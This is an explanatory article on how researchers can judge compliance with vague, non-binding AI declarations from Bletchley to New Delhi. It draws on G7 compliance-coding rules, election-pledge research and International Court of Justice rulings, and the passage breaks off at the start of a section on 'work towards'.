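# Measuring compliance with vague, non-binding AI declarations

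## What AI declarations promise and what keeping a promise means

An AI declaration is a public text in which governments or companies agree on aims for artificial intelligence without creating any legal obligation. International summits have produced them regularly since 2023. Many sentences in these texts only describe AI or praise somebody's work. Others are commitments by the signatories to do something, such as cooperate on safety research, consider a proposal or work towards sharing information. To judge whether the signatories kept such a promise, a researcher has to decide what would count as keeping it. This is difficult because the verbs are vague, few sentences include a date, and no court hears disputes about the declarations. International lawyers and political scientists faced the same difficulty long before AI declarations existed, in agreements on whaling, the ozone layer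 and arms control, and most of the concepts a researcher needs come from that work.

### The declarations from Hiroshima to New Delhi

On 30 October 2023, in a statement on their Hiroshima AI Process, the leaders of the G7 (2023), a forum of seven large democracies in which the European Union also takes part, called on organisations that build advanced AI to commit to a new code of conduct. The *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* describes its eleven actions as "voluntary guidance", and the fourth begins "Work towards responsible information sharing". Two days later, Britain opened the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including China and the United States, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), which the UK government published. New Zealand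 joined a year later. In the declaration, the countries and the EU "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" on the risks of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models.

The follow-up summit in Seoul, in May 2024, produced three texts. In the *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), issued on 21 May, the leaders of ten countries and the EU "strive to promote cooperation on safety research". The same day, a group of companies agreed the *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), which the UK government describes as "in furtherance of safe and trustworthy AI". Sixteen developers signed at the summit and more organisations had joined by February 2025, according to *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) from ITU, the UN telecommunications agency. On 22 May, ministers from twenty-seven countries and the EU issued the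 *Seoul Ministerial Statement for Advancing AI Safety, Innovation and Inclusivity* (2024), in which a typical phrase is "we plan to share best practices". China, which signed at Bletchley, is not on the ministers' list.

The Paris summit of February 2025 widened the agenda well beyond safety, as its statement's title, with AI "for People and the Planet", suggests. By Kirton's (2025) count in *G7 AI Governance*, sixty-two countries, the EU and the African Union accepted the statement, while the United States and Britain refused. Both endorsed the declaration of the next summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026 (AI Impact Summit, 2026). It lists eighty-seven countries, including China and Russia, plus the EU and a UN agricultural fund. The total reached ninety-one within days, as the Indian news agency IANS reported in *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI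 Impact* (2026). The declaration's characteristic phrase is "take note of", which the signatories apply to seven items. They label five of these voluntary, and the other two are playbooks.

### Why governments choose texts without legal force

Lawyers call non-binding declarations soft law. The term has no accepted definition, but it usually covers written norms that lack legal force but whose drafters still expect them to steer conduct. Habuka and Socol de la Osa (2025), in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, apply it to many published AI guidelines and principles because these are not legally binding. By contrast, the Council of Europe's convention on AI, adopted in May 2024, is a treaty that places duties on the states that become parties to it.

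Dinah Shelton, a law professor, directed a three-year study of soft law for the American Society of International Law. *Commitment and Compliance* (2000), the Carnegie Endowment's notice of a talk she gave on the findings, says states use such non-binding texts to strengthen their commitment to existing agreements, reaffirm norms and prepare for later treaties. The Hiroshima code fits the last of these uses, since the G7 asked companies to follow it while governments develop more enduring or detailed rules.

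Disagreement is another reason for vague wording. Abbott, Keohane and colleagues (2000), in *The Concept of Legalization*, observe that states often turn to intermediate forms of legalization when they contest the norms and guard their sovereignty, making stronger terms unacceptable. On their account, vague drafting is generally deliberate, not a lapse of skill. Abbott and Snidal (2000), in *Hard and Soft Law in International Governance*, also stress that states, firms and activists often prefer softer forms. The AI texts show signs of this. At Bletchley the signatories recognised that their approaches "may differ based on national circumstances", and in New Delhi they promised to foster shared understanding "while respecting national sovereignty". Washington and London refused the Paris statement and then endorsed the New Delhi one, which mostly takes note of things. This is at least consistent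 with the idea that weaker wording attracts more signatures, though the two summits differed in much else.

Non-binding texts are also quick to approve. The Council of the European Union's *Endorsement of the Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial intelligence* (2025) concerns the Paris statement, which EU officials class as a "non-binding instrument". It records that the final wording arrived on 4 February 2025 and that the secretariat asked member states' representatives the same day to clear it by written procedure. The summit opened on 10 February. A treaty would have had to be signed and ratified before it could enter into force.

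### Precision, obligation and delegation

A declaration can be non-binding without being vague. Abbott and colleagues separate these two properties, along with a third, in a scheme that political scientists built for treaties but that suits declarations well. *Obligation* is the degree to which a rule legally binds an actor, so that the rules, procedures and arguments of international law apply to what the actor does. *Precision* is the degree to which a rule unambiguously defines the conduct it requires, permits or forbids. *Delegation* is the degree to which the parties have given outsiders authority to implement, interpret and apply the rules, to settle disputes and possibly to make further rules. Each property can vary without the others.

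A text can therefore be non-binding yet precise. The best-known example is the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, a Cold War accord on security and cooperation in Europe. The parties specified that it could not be registered with the United Nations as a treaty would be, but they wrote it in moderately precise terms. Conversely, the Vienna Convention of 1985 on the ozone layer was a binding treaty, but most of its substantive commitments were general or only encouraged action. Governments added the precise rules two years later, in the Montreal Protocol. Binding treaties can also use soft verbs, so the verb alone does not show whether a text is binding. The founding treaty of the International Monetary Fund, for example, obliges members only to "endeavor" to adopt certain policies and to "seek to promote" stability.

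Abbott and colleagues place the G7 itself low on all three dimensions. That was fair for summit diplomacy in 2000, but the Hiroshima code is more mixed. Under its third action, developers should publish a transparency report for every significant new release, covering, for example, its safety evaluations, its limitations and the results of red-teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its faults. A researcher can look for the report and check its contents. Under the fourth action, developers should "work towards" sharing information "as appropriate", and it is hard to know what to look for. Neither action is legally binding, but they differ in precision, so a researcher has to judge precision for each sentence rather than for the whole document.

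A precise rule does not always restrain behavior more than a vague one. Abbott and colleagues imagine drivers who normally go 50 miles an hour and take "slowly" to mean 10 miles an hour below their usual speed. A "drive slowly" sign would slow these drivers to 40, while a 55-mile-an-hour limit would not slow them at all. Still, Abbott and colleagues expect that parties will usually interpret vague rules in their own favor, especially where delegation is low.

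The AI declarations are weakest on this dimension, which matters a good deal for measurement. With a rule, such as a speed limit, the community decides in advance what is unacceptable. With a standard, such as "do not drive recklessly", it decides afterwards, case by case, usually through a court. Standards work in domestic law because courts exist and build up precedents. Abbott and colleagues note that in most of international relations, the actors a vague norm should govern are also the ones who interpret it. They even say that many treaty provisions are too general for anyone to assess compliance meaningfully. A promise to "cooperate" on AI safety is a standard with no court to interpret it. In the Hiroshima code, the G7 did commit to develop proposals for monitoring tools, but such proposals fall well short of a body with authority to rule on compliance.

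Whether any of this affects how well states behave is an empirical question. *Commitment and Compliance* (Shelton, 2000), the book from Shelton's study, reports four factors that the study's leaders predicted would affect compliance with soft law: the institutional setting, regional diversity, the type of obligation, and how general or specific the norm is.

### Compliance, implementation and effectiveness

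Compliance with a declaration is the match between a signatory's conduct and what the commitment says. *Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Raustiala, 2000) argues that compliance alone reveals almost nothing about whether a promise did any good, and distinguishes it from implementation and effectiveness. Implementation is the process of putting a commitment into practice through legislation, regulations, new institutions and enforcement. Effectiveness is the degree to which a rule brings about desired changes in behaviour. *The Implementation and Effectiveness of International Environmental Commitments* (Victor, Raustiala and Skolnikoff, 1998) defines both terms in nearly the same way, but adds to effectiveness the condition that the changed behaviour should help to solve the problem.

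Raustiala's cases show that compliance, implementation and effectiveness don't always occur together. For most of their history, the international whaling treaties set total catch quotas at roughly what the industry wanted to catch, so the quotas changed almost nothing even though compliance looked nearly perfect. Evidence later emerged that the Soviet Union had falsified its figures. When the economies of the former Soviet states collapsed, output and pollution fell, and those states complied fully with many of their environmental treaties without implementing them. Their compliance would probably end when the factories reopened.

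In the reverse case, a demanding rule can achieve more than an easy one even when people break it. Los Angeles failed for decades to meet the air quality standards of the US Clean Air Act. But the number of days a year on which it exceeded the ozone limit fell from as many as 180 in the late 1980s to an estimated 60 or fewer in 1999, and Raustiala thinks the Act deserves part of the credit.

Whether high compliance means a commitment had an effect depends on how its standard compares with the baseline, an estimate of what the signatories would have done without it. If the standard is at or below the baseline, compliance will be high but the commitment will have no effect. Governments write their own international promises and nobody can outvote them, so they can set standards this low and largely determine their compliance rate when they draft the text.

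Another set of terms distinguishes the stages that follow a promise. *Follow-through* is everything a signatory does afterwards that bears on the commitment, whether or not it is enough. Its *outputs* are the resulting rules, bodies and reports. The *outcome* is the change in behaviour, and the *impact* is the change in the underlying problem. Implementation mostly produces outputs, while effectiveness concerns the outcomes and impacts that the commitment caused. Raustiala prefers to assess effectiveness by behaviour alone, because so many forces act on a complex problem that analysts often cannot tell which of them changed it. Impact is still worth considering for AI, because a company may test its models more often without making any accident less likely.

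### One promise from Seoul

A promise that ministers made in Seoul illustrates all these terms. They planned to work with companies, civil society and academia to identify the thresholds at which the risk from a frontier model would be severe without mitigation, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before the Paris summit. The promise is fairly precise for a text of this kind, with a subject, a list of partners and a deadline of 10 February 2025. But it creates no obligation, and the ministers gave no outside body the authority to judge the result.

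Implementation here would be work inside governments, such as a safety institute assigning staff, inviting developers to a workshop or paying for a study. A paper proposing thresholds would be an output. If a developer then held back a model because it had crossed a threshold, that would be an outcome. The impact would be a lower chance of the harms the ministers named, such as a model helping non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons, or evading human oversight.

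Ministers who circulated a paper in January 2025 would have complied even if every developer ignored it. The promise could also have been effective without compliance, if the talks had produced no paper by February but had persuaded one developer to adopt thresholds. Its effect is hard to isolate, because sixteen companies had pledged, one day before the ministers met, to publish frameworks for severe risks ahead of the same summit. Some thresholds would probably have appeared before Paris even if the ministers had done nothing, much as pollution fell in the former Soviet states without help from the treaties.

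Suppose that one of the twenty-seven governments held a single workshop with two AI companies and a university in the autumn of 2024, and published nothing. Whether it kept its promise depends on the coding rule, which is the written instruction followed by a coder (a person or program that turns evidence into a category or a number). The government complied under a rule that accepts any collaboration on the subject, failed under one that requires a written proposal before the deadline, and partly complied under one with a middle grade. All three rules are consistent with the text, because the ministers stated only a plan and an ambition, and a government that tried and gave up could claim to have had both.

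Other commitments are even looser, which makes them hard to break. To break the Bletchley promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation, a country would have to withdraw from the talks or at least let them stagnate, and it might be able to defend itself by pointing to one more meeting. A promise to "take note of" a charter is almost impossible to break, because the signatories took note of it by signing.

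A high score for promises like these is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the coding rule that produced it. Kirton writes for the G7 Research Group, a University of Toronto team that grades G7 members' compliance with their summit commitments. He reports that compliance with the AI commitments the group has graded averaged 92%, and he concludes that governments do at home what their leaders promise at summits. The average is based on four assessments. Even if it measures compliance accurately, it doesn't show whether the promises changed anything, and a stricter rule could lower it even if every government had behaved the same way.

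## Deciding which sentences count as commitments

Before scoring a declaration, a researcher has to decide which of its sentences are promises. Political scientists have two established ways of doing this. Coders at the University of Toronto keep almost any sentence in which summit leaders bind themselves politically to future action. Scholars of election campaigns keep only promises they can test. Given the same AI declaration, the two groups would score different sets of sentences.

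### The Toronto group and its manual

The G7 Research Group is a network of scholars, students and professionals founded in 1987. Its volunteers have graded G7 members on selected summit promises every year since the 1996 Lyon summit, and sister groups do the same for the G20 and the BRICS countries. Coders in all three groups follow the Global Governance Program's *Compliance Coding Manual for International Institutional Commitments* (current version 21 May 2026).

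The method predates the group's reports. *Economic summit declarations, 1975-1989* (von Furstenberg and Daniels, 1992) examined the written record of the early summits, and Daniels (1993) scored the undertakings of the first fifteen. Toronto based its three-point scale on their work and adopted their distinction between an instrument, which is an action a government controls, and a welfare outcome, which is the result the government wants. The manual cites a 1999 study by Ella Kokotsis, who still contributes to the project, for its definition of a commitment.

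### Five criteria and three lists of verbs

Under that definition, a commitment is a public statement of intent that meets five criteria: it must be discrete, precise, politically binding and future-oriented, and it must have what the manual calls "we-ness".

Discreteness means that coders can separate one promise from the next. Each commitment needs an instrument, an outcome or both.

A commitment is precise if the group can identify and measure what the leaders promised. "Peace" and "prosperity" are usually too general on their own, whereas "growth" passes because economists measure it by gross domestic product. The group doesn't always apply this test strictly. For example, the *2025 G7 Kananaskis Summit Final Compliance Report* (van Nieuwstadt and Goheen, 2026) includes a sentence in which the leaders "reiterate our commitment to peace and stability in the Middle East", although it names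 a region but no action.

Coders judge whether a sentence is politically binding mainly by its verb. Sentences with verbs such as "commit", "agree", "pledge", "will", "seek", "intend to" and "continue to" count as commitments. Those with "encourage", "promote", "support", "stand ready to" and "should" sometimes count, depending on the context. Those with "welcome", "urge", "note", "emphasize", "look forward to" and "recognize the importance" never do. A promise to support an institution's work counts, but support for its principles or role does not.

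A commitment must be future-oriented, which excludes praise for past action and statements that only set an agenda, such as calling sustainable development a critical concern. A promise to continue doing something still counts, on the assumption that the action would lapse or weaken if the leaders did not renew the promise.

We-ness means that the signatories, or an institution they control, have to act. The G7 can commit itself by writing that the OECD, a club of mostly rich economies, should do something, because G7 countries dominate the OECD, but not by writing that developing countries should. The eleven actions in the Hiroshima code of conduct are addressed to AI developers, so a coder grading governments would exclude them and keep only what the G7 promised to do itself, such as developing proposals for monitoring tools. A coder grading companies could include the actions for any developer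 that had adopted the code.

### Splitting one sentence

One of the AI promises from Kananaskis shows roughly how a coder would use the manual's rules to arrive at a number. The leaders promised to "Sustain investments in AI adoption programs" for small and medium-sized firms, "including" help for these firms in getting computing power and digital infrastructure.

1. Find out who has to act. The sentence has no subject, so the coder takes "we will" from the surrounding text. G7 members would do the investing, which satisfies we-ness.
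2. Check the verb. "Sustain" implies that the investments already exist, but a promise to continue still counts.
3. Look for an instrument and an outcome. The instrument is investment in adoption programs. The leaders only imply the outcome, wider use of AI by small firms, but an instrument alone is enough.
4. Look at the words that join the parts. A list after "including" does not automatically contain separate instruments, so access to compute and infrastructure remains part of the investment promise.

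The coder counts one commitment, as does the group, which lists the sentence as 2025-13. If the leaders had written "and support access to compute and digital infrastructure", the coder would probably have counted two, because running an adoption program and opening up a data center are different instruments. A coder who also separated compute from other infrastructure would have counted three. If the leaders had written "or support" instead of "and support", the count would have stayed at one, because the governments could have chosen either action.

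Repetition also raises the count, because coders treat a promise repeated at a later summit as a separate commitment and can score it again. If the G7 repeated its promise to small firms at each of the next four summits, the total would rise from one to five even though the governments had promised nothing new.

Applying the rule for "and" takes a good deal of judgment. The word generally divides a sentence into two commitments unless the two parts are very similar. The group seems to have split a sentence on migration this way, since the promises to "enhance border management and enforcement" and to dismantle smuggling and trafficking gangs have consecutive numbers and share an opening. But it counted only one commitment in a promise to foster a common understanding of transnational repression, raise awareness of it and promote accountability. The manual also gives conflicting guidance on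 pledges that list several measures towards one outcome. It advises that such measures do not usually make separate commitments, but counts two in a pledge to reduce energy imports through conservation and alternative sources. *Compliance with G8 Commitments* (Juricevic 2000), an older Toronto study, used a simpler rule that parts serving a single goal make a single commitment, which would count the energy pledge as one.

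These choices affect comparisons over time. Toronto's coders found 15 commitments at the first summit in 1975 and 128 at Lyon in 1996. The G7 Research Group's *List of Individual Commitments* has 61 for Paris in 1989, and the Kananaskis total is 148. The leaders have certainly written longer texts. But the Global Governance Program notes that coders have recently tended to break commitments into single instruments and outcomes, so part of the increase may come from the coding.

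### Election pledges and the test of testability

Research on election promises starts from a different requirement. Gerald Pomper studied American parties' pledges in 1968, and Terry Royed and others later extended the approach to comparisons between countries. The largest such comparison, *The Fulfillment of Parties' Election Pledges* (Thomson, Royed and colleagues, 2017), covers more than 20,000 pledges from 57 campaigns in 12 countries. An earlier manuscript of the article (2016) covers 18,743 pledges from 54 campaigns and explains the coding in detail.

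By their definition, a pledge promises a single act or result, and researchers must be able to establish clearly whether it happened. The strength of the verb matters much less than in Toronto. "We support" and "we favor" can introduce a pledge if the party's support is unequivocal. But "we will ensure that our government shows respect for families" is only rhetoric, despite its firm verb, because no evidence could settle whether it happened.

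This is the narrow definition. Some earlier work on the United States and Britain used a broader one, which also counts promises where the coder has to decide part of what would fulfil them. A coder using the narrow definition would drop a promise to "strengthen" AI safety research, for example, while one using the broader definition might keep it and decide that a larger research budget would fulfil it. The comparative project recoded older data to the narrow definition so that "pledge" would mean the same thing in every country.

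By this standard, politicians keep more promises than they are reputed to. In the manuscript's data, parties that entered government at least partly fulfilled 59% of their pledges (5,044 of 8,547). The figure was 86% for British governing parties, which all governed alone with a majority. Parties governing alone did better than parties in coalitions, even without a parliamentary majority. Within coalitions, the prime minister's party had 85% higher odds of fulfilling a pledge than its partners.

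Parties kept promises to leave things as they were more often than any other kind. They at least partly fulfilled 671 of 755 such pledges, or 89%, compared with 56% of their other pledges. Thomson and colleagues exclude these pledges from their main statistical models because keeping a policy in place is a different achievement from changing one. Toronto counts promises to "continue" and "sustain" like any others, so its averages combine the two kinds.

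Testability reduces disagreement between coders but does not remove it. Nine researchers independently coded part of the Canadian Conservatives' 2008 manifesto and together found 99 pledges. On average, any given pair of coders both identified 74% of them. This measure is strict, because a pledge found only by a third coder lowers the score even for two coders who agreed perfectly with each other. Agreement within the separate country studies ranged from 80% in Ireland to 94% in Sweden. It was 84% in the American and British studies, which used a broader definition.

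Agreement on fulfilment was higher. Seven researchers graded 40 pledges as fully, partially or not fulfilled, and pairs of them agreed 93% of the time. But they all used evidence gathered by a country specialist, so the test does not show whether they would have found the same evidence themselves. The two percentages also measure different things. Still, they suggest that researchers can disagree at least as much about what a party promised as about whether it delivered.

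*Narrow but underdetermined*, a critique of the narrow definition based on a real coding exercise, offers some reasons for this. Coders may weigh parts of a statement differently, a concept may have a non-obvious meaning, and different audiences may understand the same word differently. All three problems are likely in AI declarations, where a term like "safe" can mean anything from reliable software to preventing catastrophe.

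### What happens to a declaration full of "consider"

Suppose that ministers write, "We will consider creating a shared register of AI incidents." A Toronto coder would probably count this as a commitment. "Consider" is on none of Toronto's three lists, but "will" is on the first, and elsewhere the Global Governance Program describes commitments to consider something as weakly binding. The group also scored a Kananaskis commitment that has the leaders "exploring all options" to put pressure on Russia. A coder of election pledges would discard the sentence about the register, because ministers can consider something without leaving any evidence that they did. The same coder could keep a promise to put the register on the agenda of a particular meeting, although that promise would be easy to fulfil.

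The two approaches also divide the real AI texts, though some cases are close.

| Wording | Toronto rules | Narrow pledge rules |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley: "resolve to intensify and sustain our cooperation" | Commitment, since "resolve" is close to "are determined to" | Rhetoric, since no specific action would settle it |
| Seoul ministers: "we plan to share best practices" | Commitment, since "plan to" is close to "intend to" | Probably rhetoric, since the ministers did not specify which practices or when |
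| Kananaskis: sustain investments in AI adoption programs | Commitment | Pledge to keep the status quo, if budgets are public |
| New Delhi: "take note of" | No commitment | No pledge |

The choice of which sentences to count can greatly change the compliance score. A declaration might contain twenty promises, fifteen to consider or explore something and five to do something specific. Suppose that over the next year the governments discuss all fifteen subjects and carry out one of the five specific actions. A coder who counts every promise and accepts discussion as consideration would score compliance at sixteen out of twenty, or 80%, while a coder who counts only the five testable promises would score it at one out of five, or 20%.

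Both figures are correct, but the 80% consists mostly of talks, which the coder could hardly have scored as failures, and the 20% leaves out three-quarters of what the governments wrote. Under the second method, a declaration with no testable promises would get no score, even though the lack of such promises may be the most important thing about it. A researcher can avoid both problems by scoring the testable promises separately and reporting how many sentences the rules discarded.

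### Twenty commitments out of 148

The Toronto group scores only a small share of the commitments it extracts. For Kananaskis it chose 20 "priority" commitments out of 148. Van Nieuwstadt and Goheen report average compliance of 80% with those 20, but the other 128 have no score.

The 20 commitments are not a random sample. Their number depends partly on how many assessors are available. Members of the group rank the commitments for importance and balance, sometimes with outside partners, and include at least two from each priority theme of the summit and at least one from every document that contains any. As secondary criteria, they can prefer commitments that governments can fulfil within a year, that have reliable public information and that are easy to write scoring rules for. These preferences are sensible for volunteers with a deadline, but they make slow, secret or vague promises more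 likely to go unscored, and there is no reason to assume that governments keep those at the same rate.

With only 20 commitments, the choice of which to include can change the average noticeably. All members fully complied with four of them, and without those four the average would fall from 80% to 75%. Without the three lowest-scoring commitments, which concern a roadmap for critical minerals, countries in debt and a common understanding of transnational repression, it would rise to 86%. The six digital economy commitments average 91% and the other fourteen average 76%, so selecting fewer digital commitments would have somewhat lowered the G7's reported compliance. Only two of the six are directly about AI, and both scored 88%.

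Changes from year to year are hard to interpret for the same reason. The final score was 96% for the 2023 summit and 92% for 2024. The drop to 80% may mean that governments behaved worse, but it may also mean that the promises were harder to keep, and the averages alone are not enough to distinguish the two.

### The Shenzhen agreement

All these rules assume that there is a text. On 19 November 2026, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". SI stands for "super intelligence", the Trump administration's term for AI. The Reuters report of his remarks, carried by AsiaOne as *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), cites no written text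 of the agreement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how the agreement will work.

Going by Bessent's words alone, the agreement meets several of Toronto's criteria. "Agree" is on the list of verbs that count, the promise concerns future conduct, and the two governments would have to act themselves. But the manual also requires a collective, public statement, and it is meant for written summit documents. The reported wording here comes from one member of one government, describing the trip's achievements on television.

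Bessent also described the agreement in more than one way. He first referred to "any military decisions", then said the technology should not be autonomous for "major military actions", and later in the interview spoke of launching a "major military operation". The first phrase would cover a drone's choice of a single target, and perhaps software that assigns supplies, while the last might cover only the start of a large attack. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or that somebody watches a screen. A coder would have to choose between these interpretations before looking at any evidence, most of which would be secret.

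An agreement the same governments announced two months earlier is much easier to code because each government published a text. Berkowitz (2026) reported it at the time in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, and ChinaTechNews.com (2026) quotes the two versions in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*. Both versions include a further exchange on the risks and benefits of AI, scheduled for November 2026, and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Anyone can check whether the exchange took place and whether the channel exists.

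The two texts can produce slightly different counts. In the White House version, the countries "established" the dialogue, which is a completed act, so two commitments remain for the future. In the Chinese version, they agree on its establishment, which a coder could count as a third commitment.

The Shenzhen agreement has no published text, so it seems better to list it separately as a reported agreement, with the speaker, the date and each version of the wording, and to leave it out of any average unless both governments have put it in writing. A strict coder would record no commitment and omit what may be the most consequential promise of the year, while a lenient coder would take the terms from a single official's paraphrase. The score would depend largely on which version the coder used. For example, if the agreement covers only the launch of major operations, both governments may have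 been complying before they made it.

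## Tests for "cooperate", "consider" and "work towards"

After classifying a sentence as a commitment, a coder has to decide what would count as fulfilling it. This is clear for a promise to publish a report by June, but not for "cooperate", "consider" and "work towards", which AI declarations rely on heavily. A usable test for one of these verbs defines the least conduct that would satisfy it, the conduct that would breach it, and the records that would show which occurred. The coder should write the test before looking at any evidence, because it is easy to find a meaning of "cooperate" that fits whatever a government did.

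A coder can look for help in the dictionary at the back of the Global Governance Program's manual, which defines words that recur in summit texts, though many entries are blank. Another source is the case law of the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN court that settles legal disputes between states. Its judges have had to decide whether governments really cooperated with their neighbours or took advice into account. Those cases concern binding duties, mostly under treaties, so the rulings don't establish what the signatories of a declaration owe each other. A coder can still learn from what evidence the judges asked to see and why some of it didn't persuade them.

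### Promises of conduct and promises of result

Lawyers distinguish obligations of result from obligations of conduct. A builder who agrees to finish a house by May has an obligation of result, and breaks it if the house is unfinished by then. A doctor has an obligation of conduct, which is to treat the patient with proper care. The doctor can meet that obligation even if the patient dies, or break it even if the patient recovers.

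An obligation of conduct usually requires due diligence, roughly the effort one could reasonably expect from a party in that position. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the ICJ considered a treaty that required the two countries to coordinate measures, through a joint commission, to avoid changes in the ecological balance of their shared river. The court classed this as an obligation of conduct, so it asked whether Uruguay had refused to coordinate. It found that Argentina had not convincingly shown a refusal.

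The Toronto dictionary contains the same distinction without the legal labels. "Ensure" means to make certain that something happens, so it refers to a result. For "determined to assist", success depends on acting in the area, not necessarily on what the action achieves.

The ICJ returned to the subject in its advisory opinion of 23 July 2025 on states' climate change obligations. The judges treated the Paris Agreement's requirement to prepare and submit national climate plans as an obligation of result, and its requirement to pursue measures to achieve the plans' aims as an obligation of conduct. A state that uses all the means at its disposal does not act wrongfully if it misses the objective. But the judges also held that submitting a plan is not enough, because its content matters too. The diligence they expect depends partly on a country's capabilities.

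"Cooperate", "consider" and "work towards" all promise conduct. A signatory that promised to work towards a common standard may have kept its word even if talks on the standard collapse, while one that did nothing has broken it even if the talks succeed. But the climate opinion is a useful warning against accepting any effort at all as compliance.

### "Cooperate"

The manual defines cooperation as "the action or process of working together to the same end". Under this definition, each party has to do something for a shared purpose. Two governments that separately fund research on the same risk, without exchanging anything, are working in parallel rather than together.

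To satisfy "cooperate", a party must at least contribute something the other parties can use, such as data, staff, test results or comments on a draft. The Pulp Mills case suggests adding a second requirement, that the party tell its partners about its own plans in time for them to respond.

Under a 1975 treaty between Argentina and Uruguay, a country planning works that might affect the River Uruguay had to inform the joint commission, notify the other country if the commission saw a risk of significant damage or could not decide, and negotiate if the other country objected. Uruguay licensed two pulp mills on its bank. The two foreign ministers reached an understanding in March 2004, and in May 2005 the governments set up a technical group to negotiate. But Uruguay issued the initial environmental permits without giving the commission information it had requested several times, and sent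 Argentina the environmental assessments only afterwards. It also authorised construction before the negotiating period ended. The judges found, by thirteen votes to one, that Uruguay had breached its procedural duties to cooperate.

The ICJ (2010) held that neither country could abandon the agreed channel on its own and put another in its place. It rejected Uruguay's argument that the commission was only a convenience and that the two countries were free to deal with each other directly. The court also held that a country must inform the commission once its plan is "sufficiently developed" for a preliminary assessment, even if no full environmental impact study exists yet (quoted in a commentary on the UN Watercourses Convention's *Article 12*).

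The duty to cooperate also had limits. Once the negotiating period expired without agreement in February 2006, the treaty no longer barred Uruguay from building. Argentina had a right to early notice and honest talks but no veto. The judges also found, by eleven votes to three, that Uruguay had not breached its duties to protect the river. They explained that a country must both follow the procedure and protect the environment, and that doing one does not fulfil the duty to do the other.

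A coder can't apply all of this to AI. The river treaty set periods of 30 and 180 days, but a declaration that only promises cooperation sets none, so a coder can't fairly fail a government for missing a deadline. A coder can reasonably ask whether partners heard about a decision while they could still influence it. Suppose that two national safety institutes test models together, and one government decides to stop sharing the results. It may still be cooperating, at least until it stops, if it raises the matter with its partner beforehand, but not if the partner finds out from a press release.

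Other breaches are refusing reasonable requests without explanation and withdrawing from the shared work. The 2025 climate opinion supports the emphasis on joint action. The judges regarded cooperation as a duty under general international law, partly because uncoordinated efforts by individual states may not produce a meaningful result. They also left states some choice about how to cooperate.

The best records of cooperation are dated and show who did what, such as joint papers with named contributors, data-sharing agreements, requests and the replies to them, and notices of planned changes. To test the Bletchley promise to "intensify and sustain" cooperation, a coder would also need a record of how much cooperation there was in November 2023. The manual's definition of "intensify" is little help because it reads "increase existing actors", presumably a mistake for "actions".

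### "Consider"

The dictionary has no entry for "consider". Kirton (2026), in *Ambition-Adjusted G7 Commitments and Compliance*, ranks it with weak verbs such as "monitor", "assess" and "reflect on", but does not say what would satisfy it. The nearest definition in the manual is for "review", a formal assessment made with the intention of changing something if necessary.

The Toronto group has scored at least one such promise. At Lyon in 1996, the leaders wrote that they would "assess compliance with international environmental agreements and consider options for enhancing compliance". Of the 21 Lyon commitments with scores, it is the only one in which they promised to consider anything. It scored 57%, a little more than a group would get if every member earned the middle grade. The score covers both halves of the sentence, so one cannot tell from it how the coder treated any government that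 assessed compliance thoroughly but never considered options for improving it.

In ordinary usage, to consider a proposal is to think about it with some care before deciding. A coder cannot observe thinking but can look for the traces it normally leaves, as the judges did when they faced a very similar problem in the ICJ's *Whaling in the Antarctic* (2014).

Australia had sued Japan over a programme that killed whales in the Southern Ocean under permits for scientific research. The International Whaling Commission, which governs whaling under a 1946 treaty, had recommended that governments take into account whether research could achieve its aims without killing whales. These recommendations were not binding. But because the treaty's members had a duty to cooperate with the commission, the ICJ held that they should give "due regard" to such recommendations. Japan accepted that it was legally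 obliged to do so.

The judges thought Japan's research plan should have included some analysis of non-lethal methods, though they did not require Japan to follow the advice or to kill whales only as a last resort. The new programme raised the annual target for minke whales from about 400 to about 850, and added 50 fin and 50 humpback whales. Australia's experts said non-lethal techniques had also improved a good deal over the previous twenty years.

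During the hearings, a judge asked Japan what analysis it had done before setting these numbers. Japan pointed to two documents. One was a single page from 1997 that summarised a disagreement among the commission's scientists about the previous programme. The other was an unpublished paper from 2007, two years after the new programme began, which also dealt with the previous one and gave conclusions without analysis. The plan's section on why lethal methods were necessary was two short paragraphs long and mentioned no feasibility studies. The judges found no evidence that Japan had studied the alternatives, either at the start or later, and noted that Japan had not explained why.

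The judges called the missing analysis "difficult to reconcile" with the duty of due regard, but did not declare a separate breach of that duty. The omission was one of several weaknesses that led them to rule, by twelve votes to four, that the permits were not for purposes of scientific research.

The two documents failed because neither was about the decision in question, one came too late, and neither analysed the alternatives. A good test for "consider" is therefore that a signatory should have examined the specific proposal before deciding, and should be able to give reasons. The coder doesn't need to know what officials privately wanted. The ICJ judged the whaling programme by whether its design and implementation were reasonable for its stated aims, not by the motives of individual officials.

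How much substance to require is more contentious. The ICJ found, by thirteen votes to three, that Japan had met a separate duty to submit its proposed permits to the commission's scientists for review, because it had sent them the research plan in advance with the necessary information. Charlesworth (2014) dissented on this point in *Separate opinion of Judge ad hoc Charlesworth*. She wrote that a government need not accept the scientists' assessment but "must show genuine willingness to reconsider its position", and that Japan had not done so. Cançado Trindade, another judge on the case, likewise wrote in *Separate opinion of Judge Cançado Trindade* that governments are to consider the commission's recommendations in good faith.

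Charlesworth's standard is attractive for declarations but hard for an outsider to apply, because a government that was never going to change its mind can produce the same options paper as one that was open to changing it. Timing and specificity are easier to check. A coder could treat signs of real openness, such as a consultation that led to changes in a draft, as stronger evidence without requiring them.

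### "Work towards"

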